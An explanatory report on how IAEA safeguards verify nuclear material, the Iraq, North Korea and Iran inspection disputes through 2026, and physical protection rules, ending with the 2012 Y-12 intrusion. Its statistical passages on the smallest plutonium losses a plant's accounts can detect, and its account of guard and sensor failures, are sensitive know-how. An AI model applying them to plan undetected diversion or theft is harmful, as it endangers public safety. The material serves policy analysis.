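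Nuclear accounts include some entries that an ordinary warehouse's would not. A reactor makes plutonium and uses up uranium, so its operator calculates both amounts from the power it has produced. The accounts must also allow for radioactive decay, which halves the quantity of one plutonium isotope, plutonium-241, in a little over 14 years. If a sending plant declares 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiving plant measures 95, the accounts must record the 5-kilogram difference.

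The plant operator sends its figures to a national or regional authority, which reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records and calculate how much material should be in stock. At the yearly stocktaking, they count the containers and test a selection. They can measure radiation or heat from a closed container, or send a small sample to a laboratory for chemical analysis. To check the plant's instruments, they may ask its staff to measure an IAEA-supplied standard. The agency also matches shipments reported by one country with receipts reported by another, so a false export entry would have to match the other country's records to escape this check.

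### Seals, cameras and samples

Inspectors can save a lot of time by sealing a container after measuring it, instead of measuring it again on every visit. If the seal is intact when they return, the earlier measurement still stands. Between visits, cameras record movements in places such as storage areas. Seals, cameras and visits together maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the location and quantity of the material. If the record is broken, inspectors have to establish again how much material there is and where.

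Many power reactors now run for about 18 months between refuellings, so a calendar year can pass without anyone opening the core. Inspectors verify the rest of the fuel, rely on a seal for the fuel inside the reactor, and check the core when the operator next opens it.

In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

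Inspectors sample the nuclear material itself to test the accounts. They also swipe dust from surfaces, which can reveal undeclared work. In an enrichment plant, tiny particles of uranium settle around the machines, and a laboratory can measure how highly enriched they are. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller, a safeguards specialist, as saying that since 1995 this method had dramatically improved confidence that the IAEA could detect highly enriched uranium made in a plant declared for reactor fuel. Inspectors still need the material balance because the particles do not show how many kilograms the plant made.

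All these methods depend on access. The European Union noted in June 2026 that the IAEA had been unable to verify some of Ukraine's previously declared material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. The agency still found no sign of diversion, but it could not draw its strongest conclusion.

### How much, and how soon

A significant quantity is the amount of fissile material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It includes material that would be lost in processing. It differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, adds that people often mistake it for the minimum needed to build a device.

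Conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into metal weapon components. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, and it excludes the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the weapon. The last column below gives the IAEA's standard detection goals, as Cochran reports them from the glossary then in force.

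| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

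The uranium figures are for uranium-235 only. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent, for instance, contains 1,800 kilograms of other uranium for every 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

These times determine how often inspectors must visit. If material can become a weapon component within weeks, inspectors who came once a year would discover its removal far too late. The standard goals are for inspectors to check a store of separated plutonium about twelve times a year, spent fuel about four times, and low-enriched uranium once. The IAEA may accept longer intervals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

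The agency now plans inspections by country as well as by type of plant. Its analysts list the technically plausible ways a state could obtain one significant quantity, then consider six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and what inspectors can do there. The resulting plan might require a specified probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a set time. Two countries with similar stores of nuclear material may therefore receive different numbers of visits.

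The significant quantity also affects how much work inspectors do on each visit. In a store of 100 cans, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, someone would have to empty four cans to remove a significant quantity of 8 kilograms. An inspector who tests 50 cans at random has about a 94 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If the significant quantity were 4 kilograms, only two cans would have to be emptied, and the chance of finding one with 50 tests would fall to about 75 per cent. To get back to 94 per cent, the inspector would need to test about 76 cans.

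Inspectors have to guard against both fast and slow diversion. In an abrupt diversion, the state removes a significant quantity in a single action, and the main defences are frequent visits, seals and cameras. In a protracted diversion, the state removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a balance period. Each removal may be too small to notice, so the IAEA relies much more on the material balance to reveal the total.

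### The error at a large plant

The balance works worst at plants that process plutonium in bulk. Cochran notes that spent fuel from ordinary power reactors contains about 1 per cent plutonium, and that some commercial plants can process around 800 tonnes of this fuel a year. At that rate, a plant handles about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year.

The IAEA publishes the standard errors it expects at different kinds of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. They range from 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment to 1 per cent for separating plutonium from spent fuel, except at separate waste stores, where the figure is 25 per cent. For 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, a 1 per cent error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

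If nothing is missing from the large plant, its material unaccounted for will fall within 80 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three. Suppose the IAEA sets the threshold for an alarm so that the chance of a false one is 5 per cent in a year when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 132 kilograms.

A real loss of 132 kilograms would not reliably set off this alarm. Measurement errors would push the result below the threshold about half the time. To be detected with 95 per cent probability, the loss must be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

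(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. Losing one would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6.

The agency could lower the threshold, but it would then have to investigate more operators who had diverted nothing. Better measurement would avoid this problem, but for the yearly balance to detect 8 kilograms with the same reliability, its standard error would have to fall from 80 kilograms to about 2.4, or 0.03 per cent of the plutonium passing through the plant.

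Material is easier to account for at smaller plants. Cochran also considers a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The standard error of its material balance would be about 8 kilograms, so the balance would reliably detect a loss of about 26 kilograms, which is still more than three significant quantities.

### Closing the books more often

In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, up-to-date records and shares them with the IAEA almost as soon as they change. Staff estimate how much material is in each piece of equipment, and how uncertain each estimate is, so they can draw up a balance without waiting for the yearly stocktaking.

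Suppose the large plant drew up a balance every month. Each would cover about 667 kilograms, with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 6.7 kilograms. With the same 5 per cent threshold, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 22 kilograms in a single month. But over twelve tests a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46 per cent even if no material were missing. Keeping that risk at 5 per cent for the whole year requires a higher threshold, which raises the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect in one month to about 29 kilograms. That is between three and four significant quantities, down from 33.

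Slow losses remain harder to detect. If the measurement errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel out, and the standard error for the year is about 23 kilograms. Inspectors who add up the twelve balances could then reliably detect a total loss of about 76 kilograms. But if one badly calibrated instrument reads high every month, its errors accumulate, and in the worst case the detectable loss is back at 263 kilograms. Checking instruments against independent standards is therefore as important as frequent balances. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it ignores errors in estimating how much material is inside the equipment on each closing date, and these do not shrink when the balance covers a shorter time.

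Surveillance can narrow the gap further because it does not depend on weighing the whole flow. Plutonium has to leave a building by some route, and inspectors identify those routes by comparing the plant with its declared design. An intact seal is equally good evidence for a large store and a small one. But camera footage cannot be converted into kilograms, so combining it with the accounts requires judgement. The 263-kilogram figure is therefore a limit on what the yearly accounts can detect alone, and a state that tried to remove that much would also have to avoid the other checks.

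### The dispute over the numbers

A standing group of technical advisers proposed the detection goals to the IAEA in 1977. Cochran argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were technically indefensible and should be about one-eighth as large. He based this conclusion on earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group.

He also objected to how the significant quantity changes at 20 per cent enrichment. It is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which is below that level, and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. A state with uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent could therefore hold enough uranium-235 for three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium while the IAEA counted only one.

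Cochran accepted the estimate that metal could be made into weapon components in seven to ten days. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos took nine days or less in 1945 to make the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb. He was puzzled that the IAEA had set a detection goal of one month for material that could become components in ten days. In 2005 he added that inspections were less frequent than even the IAEA's goals required, because of money shortages and resistance from member states.

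He also thought that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert one significant quantity a month without detection. That is too strong for the yearly balance in the example above, because twelve such losses would total 96 kilograms and set off the alarm about one time in three. But the balance would still miss the loss about two times in three, and any alarm would come long after the first diversion.

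The US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. Moore attributes the difference to different assumptions about the adversary and estimates that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often. He says the IAEA's chronic shortage of money has made the choice of threshold a political matter among its member states. He also warns that the system has an arguable "hole" if someone can divert enough for a weapon without detection.

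Moore's doubling is only a rule of thumb. Inspectors visit a plutonium store monthly because of the conversion time, so a lower significant quantity might mean testing more cans on each visit, as in the store of 100, rather than visiting more often. But Cochran points out that a much lower quantity could also change the conversion times.

Defenders of the present figures can point out that the 1977 advisers offered them, and the IAEA accepted them, as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections. The IAEA has to use such figures to send a limited number of inspectors where they will do the most good. The figures also have to help deter diversion, and a government may abandon a diversion for fear of discovery even if discovery is far from certain. The IAEA expects deterrence to increase as detection improves, but concedes that nobody can really measure it.

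This is a reasonable defence of having a planning figure, but it does not show that 8 kilograms is the right one. The cost of more inspections is a reason to tolerate a known risk, but governments should acknowledge that they are tolerating it. Halving the significant quantity, as the critics propose, would improve checks on cans and fuel assemblies, but at the large reprocessing plant it would turn 33 significant quantities into 66 without making the instruments more precise.

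Cochran's complaint about time is harder to answer, because more frequent inspections cannot make plutonium metal take longer to convert. Even if inspectors discovered missing metal on the day it disappeared, a well-prepared state would need only seven to ten days to turn it into weapon components. Cochran thought that too short for IAEA staff to report to the agency's board and for the board to go to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work. Governments can gain time by leaving plutonium in spent fuel, which the IAEA estimates would take one to three months to convert, and by doing without the plants that separate it.

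## Inspection rights in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In Iraq, North Korea and Iran, governments and inspectors had years to act, far longer than the ten days that worried Cochran. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until a war gave them access to the country. In North Korea they caught a false declaration within months, but the country still went on to build nuclear weapons. In Iran they had measured nearly all of the most sensitive uranium before they lost track of it in June 2025.

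### Iraq's other buildings

Iraq placed its nuclear material under comprehensive safeguards in 1972. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. Elsewhere on the site, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium. Routine inspections covered only agreed points in places where a state had declared nuclear material, so the inspectors had no ordinary right to enter the buildings where this work took place.

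The agency could also request a special inspection of other places if it thought a state's information was inadequate. By 1991 it had never used this power at an undeclared site, and it had little reason to start when a state's accounts balanced. The Soviet Union had hidden its smallpox weapons programme in much the same way, by keeping a declared collection in order while its army used another.

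After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons work and let inspectors go anywhere in the country. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. An Iraqi defector helped direct the search, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work the following month. That September an inspection team found documents on weapon development, and Iraqi guards held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days to try to get the papers back.

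Iraq also planned to divert material that inspectors were checking. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to recover highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps one bomb, from its safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors who visited that November found all the fuel in place because Iraq had not yet extracted the uranium, so their correct inventory did not reveal what Iraq planned to do a few weeks later. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the plan, and the agency learned of it only in 1995, after the minister who had run Iraq's weapons programmes defected.

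### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections in 1992, but requesting one amounts to a public accusation. Governments also wanted inspectors to have wider routine access. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement.

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an additional protocol |
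|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories making enrichment equipment, trade in such equipment, and ten-year plans |
| Where inspectors may go | Agreed points in declared plants, and elsewhere by special inspection | Also any place on a nuclear site, other declared locations, and further places to take samples |
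| Usual notice | A day or a week, depending on the material | A day, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting |

Under these rules, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the building next door and entered it the same morning. Iraq would also have had to declare its enrichment research and the workshops that supplied it. It might have lied about both, but that would have given inspectors more false statements to check. A state must keep its account of mines, imports, factories and research consistent, and foreign suppliers hold records of some of the same transactions.

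Environmental sampling makes nuclear work even harder to hide, because the dust it leaves is difficult to remove completely. The agency had begun taking such samples under its existing agreements, and the protocol allows it to take them in more places. If a state cannot admit inspectors to an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them nearby or by other means. The board must separately approve sampling across a whole region.

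Iraq also showed the weakness of checking each plant without asking whether a country's nuclear activities made sense as a whole. IAEA analysts now ask this through state-level evaluation, comparing a government's declarations with inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers, trade records and information from other governments. They might ask why a country with no enrichment plant is buying parts for one, or where the output of a mine went. Russia and some other states have objected that this gives too much weight to intelligence from governments with a stake in the outcome, and might lead the agency to treat countries unequally. The risk is real, but an agency that ignored such information would again be limited to checking declared fuel, as it was at Tuwaitha.

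The protocol limits inspectors' searches. The agency may not use the extra access to routinely check everything, and the host may hide commercial secrets or sensitive designs from inspectors. States can also decline the protocol, and a government planning a secret programme has reason to do so, although refusing attracts attention.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, including dust from the equipment that had handled the plutonium.

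Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, and chemical separation removes the americium that has built up, so the amount of americium in the samples showed how long ago the plutonium had been separated. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in one year and about 13 per cent in three. A single separation should have given one date, but the samples gave several, between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented.

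This proved that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. The missing plutonium might have been grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared waste, which might have shown how much was missing. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty.

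The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The next spring it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without keeping a record of each rod's position, which destroyed evidence that inspectors could have used to reconstruct the reactor's history.

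An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze the reactor and the separation plant at Yongbyon. Inspectors stayed to watch the freeze, but North Korea did not have to account fully for its past nuclear activities until much later. The freeze probably kept North Korea from separating much more plutonium for eight years. The agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, counting the notice it had given in 1993.

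The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the council took no action. It imposed sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test, in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, but North Korea expelled them in 2009. The IAEA has since monitored the country from outside, where it can see new buildings in satellite images but cannot measure the uranium inside them. In November 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that North Korea was extending its enrichment plant at Yongbyon and had finished the exterior by late October, according to *Tổng giám đốc IAEA nói gì về hoạt động làm giàu urani* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

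### What inspectors knew about Iran

Iran was much more open to inspection than North Korea. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, describes hundreds of inspections a year. Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had verified more than 20,000 installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Most of the important gaps in inspectors' knowledge of Iran's nuclear program dated from February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. Iran also ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make centrifuges, so nobody outside the country has a reliable count of those not yet installed.

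Iran also abandoned the current rule on new plants, which requires a government to tell the agency about a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. It went back to an older version, which normally lets a government wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrives. One result was that Iran did not declare a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, until just before the strikes. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that inspectors were due there on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attack. The inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

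The formal case against Iran was older. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors took environmental samples at three undeclared sites and found traces of nuclear material. They concluded that the traces came from work Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s, that Iran might have moved material and equipment elsewhere, and that its explanations were not technically credible. The agency found no credible sign of a continuing, organized weapons programme. Environmental sampling can detect nuclear work more than fifteen years later, but that is too late to count as timely detection.

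On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites was non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 to a significant quantity, the whole stock comes to:

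440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235

265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities

This figure is an upper limit, since "up to 60 per cent" may include some material enriched to a lower level. It measures the quantity of material rather than the number of weapons, and Iran would probably enrich the uranium further, to about 90 per cent, before using it in a weapon. The 8 kilograms that inspectors had not verified were about a fifth of a significant quantity, so the uncertainty before the war was small.

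Iran had another 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 per cent, which shows the oddity that Cochran complained about. This material would count as about 1.5 significant quantities if all of it were at exactly 20 per cent, but as only half of one if it were just under 20 per cent.

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and later withdrew its staff, which broke its continuity of knowledge over the uranium. Some of the uranium may be under rubble, some may have dispersed, and Iran may have moved some. As the strikes began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear material and promised to explain them later. According to Rauf, all the uranium at 60 per cent could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long, so Iran could move it without a convoy.

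Satellite images have shown vehicles coming and going near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored some of the uranium, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried. The agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That would be at least 4.8 significant quantities, but no inspector has confirmed the estimate.

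By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Iran still kept them out of the bombed sites. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its inspections for the second time. After that it visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

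An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June 2026 briefly seemed to offer a way to restore inspections. Grossi said the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow it, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). Fighting resumed within weeks.

At the end of November 2026, Iran's bombed sites were still closed to inspectors. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The standard is one check a month, so inspectors had missed about 17 checks.

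### Iran's reasons and the agency's answer

Iran mainly argues that the attacks made inspection impossible. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board in September 2026 that no country could open facilities under continuing military threat, and that the agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety. His *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) cites two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on obligations that have become impossible to perform and one on fundamental changes of circumstance. Najafi blames the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge, and points out that the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram from Iran's declared stock.

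Other Iranian officials have set political conditions. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In late November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, said that the IAEA could not demand to inspect attacked sites unless it condemned the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

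The IAEA replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. It acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. But the agreement obliges Iran to report without delay on material that an unusual event may have affected, and Iran has sent no such report. The agency says its inspectors are ready to return. In September 2025 the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures that took account of Iranian concerns, but Iran cancelled them two months later.

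Iran's safety argument is strongest for the damaged tunnels and halls, where inspectors might face unexploded bombs, toxic uranium compounds and new strikes. New strikes are a real danger, since American aircraft were still hitting Iranian military targets in November 2026. The safety argument is weaker as a reason for withholding a written report, which would put no inspector at risk. Iran might fear that a list of locations would help an attacker choose targets. That is a serious worry for a country at war, but if it justified withholding the report, safeguards would stop working whenever somebody threatened the state under inspection.

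The war also does not explain the original breach, because the board's finding of June 2025 came before the bombing and concerned years of poor cooperation over undeclared sites. Najafi is right that the agency has not shown diversion, but it has not ruled it out either, and after 17 months without access it could not honestly claim to know.

### From a finding to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors have no power to punish. They report a suspected breach to the director general, who informs the board of 35 member states. The board can find the state in non-compliance and call on it to remedy the breach. Under the agency's statute, the board must also report non-compliance to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. The board can find non-compliance without proof that the state has built a bomb or diverted nuclear material. Iran's safeguards agreement also lets the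 board act if the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted.

The Security Council can then demand access or impose sanctions. A resolution needs nine of the council's fifteen votes, and any of its five permanent members can veto it.

| | Iraq | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Searches after the 1991 war | Samples in 1992 | Samples in 2019–2020 |
| Board finds non-compliance | July 1991 | April 1993 | June 2025, after an earlier finding in 2005 |
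| Board reports to the council | July 1991 | April 1993 and February 2003 | September 2026, after an earlier report in 2006 |
| Council's response | Demanded full disclosure, with sanctions already in force | A request in 1993, nothing in 2003, sanctions after the 2006 test | Sanctions from 2006; no new action by the end of November 2026 |
| Outcome | Inspectors dismantled the programme | The state built nuclear weapons | No access to the bombed sites |

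The process can be slow even before it reaches the council. In Iran's latest case, about six years passed between the samples and the report to the council. The board waited 15 months after its own finding before referring the case. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), Sonia Farrey, speaking for the Western sponsors, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, says the referral was mandatory and the board had postponed it to give Iran more chances.

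On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto council action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). His prediction still held at the end of November.

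The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. The Security Council suspended its earlier sanctions under the deal, but if any remaining party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the council voted to keep them suspended. A veto therefore could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China reject their legal validity.

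Iran responded to the renewed sanctions by halting the Cairo agreement rather than letting inspectors back in, and it formally cancelled the agreement after the board passed a critical resolution in November 2025. A year earlier, it had responded to another board resolution by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Governments that put pressure on a state may therefore lose some of the access they want to protect. Holding back also has a drawback, since Iran had done little to carry out the Cairo agreement before cancelling it.

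Iraq was different because the council had authorized a war against it, and its defeated government accepted inspections under continuing sanctions and the threat of force. Iraq still obstructed the inspections for years, and inspectors left in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with a new mandate. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. Their own search later confirmed that Iraq had not revived the programme.

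## Protecting nuclear material against theft

An IAEA seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, but it does not keep anyone out. When the guards left Tuwaitha during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, looters broke into a store of uranium that the agency had sealed. They emptied containers onto the floor and carried some away. Inspectors who returned that June recovered most of the uranium and estimated that about 10 kilograms might have been lost. The uranium was natural and low-enriched, so nobody could have made a bomb from it directly.

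Safeguards inspectors monitor the government, whereas physical protection is the government's own defence against thieves and saboteurs. Inspectors are unarmed and leave when the visit is over, and their cameras record what happened rather than alert the police. A country can be good at physical protection and still fail on safeguards, since its excellent guards might be protecting a secret weapons programme. The reverse is also possible, because a completely honest government might lose plutonium through a badly locked door.

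### Binding rules and advice

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material took effect in 1987. The treaty text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026), deals mainly with civil material in international transport. Governments must protect such shipments at set levels and help each other recover stolen material. They must also make nuclear theft a crime and either prosecute or extradite suspects.

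The original convention contained little about how a country should guard material at home. An amendment agreed in 2005 requires each state to protect its civil nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. It took effect only in May 2016, because two-thirds of the parties had to join first. According to the IAEA, 138 of the convention's 165 parties had accepted the amendment after Mongolia joined it in April 2025. The other 27 are still bound only by the original text.

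The amendment sets out twelve principles, including an independent regulator, several layers of protection and rehearsed emergency plans. States must apply them "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The convention has no inspectors. Parties report their laws to the IAEA, and may take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of that procedure when it joins. The convention gives no body a power like that of the IAEA's board to find a state in non-compliance with safeguards.

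The convention does not cover military material, which includes most of the world's highly enriched uranium. The amendment also leaves the actions of armed forces in war to the laws of war, so its ban on sabotage would not apply to air strikes like those on Iran's plants.

The IAEA gives more detailed standards in INFCIRC/225. The current edition is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which the agency is revising. It is guidance, but some countries that export nuclear material make following it a condition of supply. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), explains that the recommendations then become binding for the exported material. A government can also write them into its own law.

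A state that wants an outside opinion can invite a team from the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service. The experts review the country's rules and visit its sites, but the government need not follow their advice. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) records five such missions in the year to June 2025. Safeguards, by contrast, apply in nearly every country.

| | What it covers | Is it binding? |
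|---|---|---|
| 1980 convention | Civil material in international transport; crimes and recovery | Yes, for its parties |
| 2005 amendment | Civil material and plants at home; sabotage | Yes, for the parties that accepted it, with wide discretion |
| INFCIRC/225 | Detailed standards for guarding material and plants | Only where a supply agreement or national law says so |
| Advisory missions | Expert review of one country's protection | No, and only on request |

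### Grading the material

The convention grades nuclear material by how useful it would be to a thief, because guarding all uranium as strictly as a bomb would waste money. The table below lists the grades for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that have not been in a reactor. The last column gives the treaty's rules for storage during international transport. INFCIRC/225 recommends a similar grading for plants.

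| Category | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, with access only for people whose trustworthiness someone has checked, and guards in close contact with a response force |
| II | More than 500 g | More than 1 kg | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and few entrances |
| III | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | Controlled access |

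The strictest protection starts at a quarter of the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. These lower thresholds make sense because thieves could combine material from thefts at several places.

Fuel that has been in a reactor may drop one security category while it gives off more than 1 gray of radiation an hour at one metre without shielding. A person standing at that distance would receive a potentially fatal dose within several hours, and the heavy shielding needed to move the fuel safely makes it hard to steal. The radiation weakens over time, so old spent fuel may need better guards than new.

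### Planning for a particular thief

A plant cannot defend itself against every imaginable attack. The national authority therefore defines a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that the plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, skills and equipment, and whether an employee might help them. The government is responsible for anything worse, such as an attack by a foreign army. Like the significant quantity, the design basis threat is a planning assumption that involves a choice about cost. A government that assumes a weaker attacker saves money but accepts more risk, and the public usually can't tell how strong an attacker it has assumed because the description is secret.

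Planners then compare the time an intruder would need with the time the guards would need. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a set of training materials on INFCIRC/225, calls anything that slows an intruder down *access delay*. Delay is useful only after someone has noticed the intruder. In an invented example, the barriers beyond the first alarm take 12 minutes to get through, and the guards can arrive 8 minutes after being sent. Guards sent as soon as the alarm sounds have 4 minutes to spare, but if the control room first takes 5 minutes to decide that the alarm is real, they arrive a minute too late.

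Several layers of detection help much more when their failures are independent. If three sensors each miss one intruder in ten and fail independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. In practice, the failures often share a cause. Underfunded maintenance can disable all three sensors, and a guard who has stopped believing alarms can ignore all of them.

Fences and alarms do little to stop theft by an employee with a pass. Plants check people's backgrounds before they work with sensitive material and repeat the checks afterwards, since money troubles or a grievance can develop years after hiring. Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with the material, so each worker can see what the other is doing. The rule is weaker if the two collude or if one trusts the other too much to watch. Material accounting can still reveal a loss that nobody saw.

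### Three activists at Y-12

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the United States and planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Early on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other antiwar activists (Liang 2012, *Security Snafu*) cut through three fences and reached the building where Y-12 keeps highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside but did not get in.

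A month later, the inspector general of the US Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the site, published *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The inquiry found that the guards knew several alarms had gone off but did not promptly send anyone to look. One officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and others heard hammering on the wall and took it for maintenance work. The officer who eventually drove up said he did not notice the intruders until they walked over to his vehicle and surrendered. He then let them wander about and take things out of their bags.

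A camera covering the area had been out of order for about six months. The site classed its cameras as less than critical, so repairs could wait, and officers checked alarms in person instead. This was meant to be temporary. A senior official thought that overuse of these checks, along with frequent false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

At Y-12, one contractor ran the alarms and cameras while another supplied the guards. Federal officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect. Some officials believed they could not order repairs under a new system that left contractors to supervise themselves. The site's official security ratings were high, but they relied on quarterly reports that drew on the contractors' own assessments. In May 2012, a government review had found a high probability of detecting intruders, though alarms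 were of little use when guards ignored them. The inspector general did not dispute the finding but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system.

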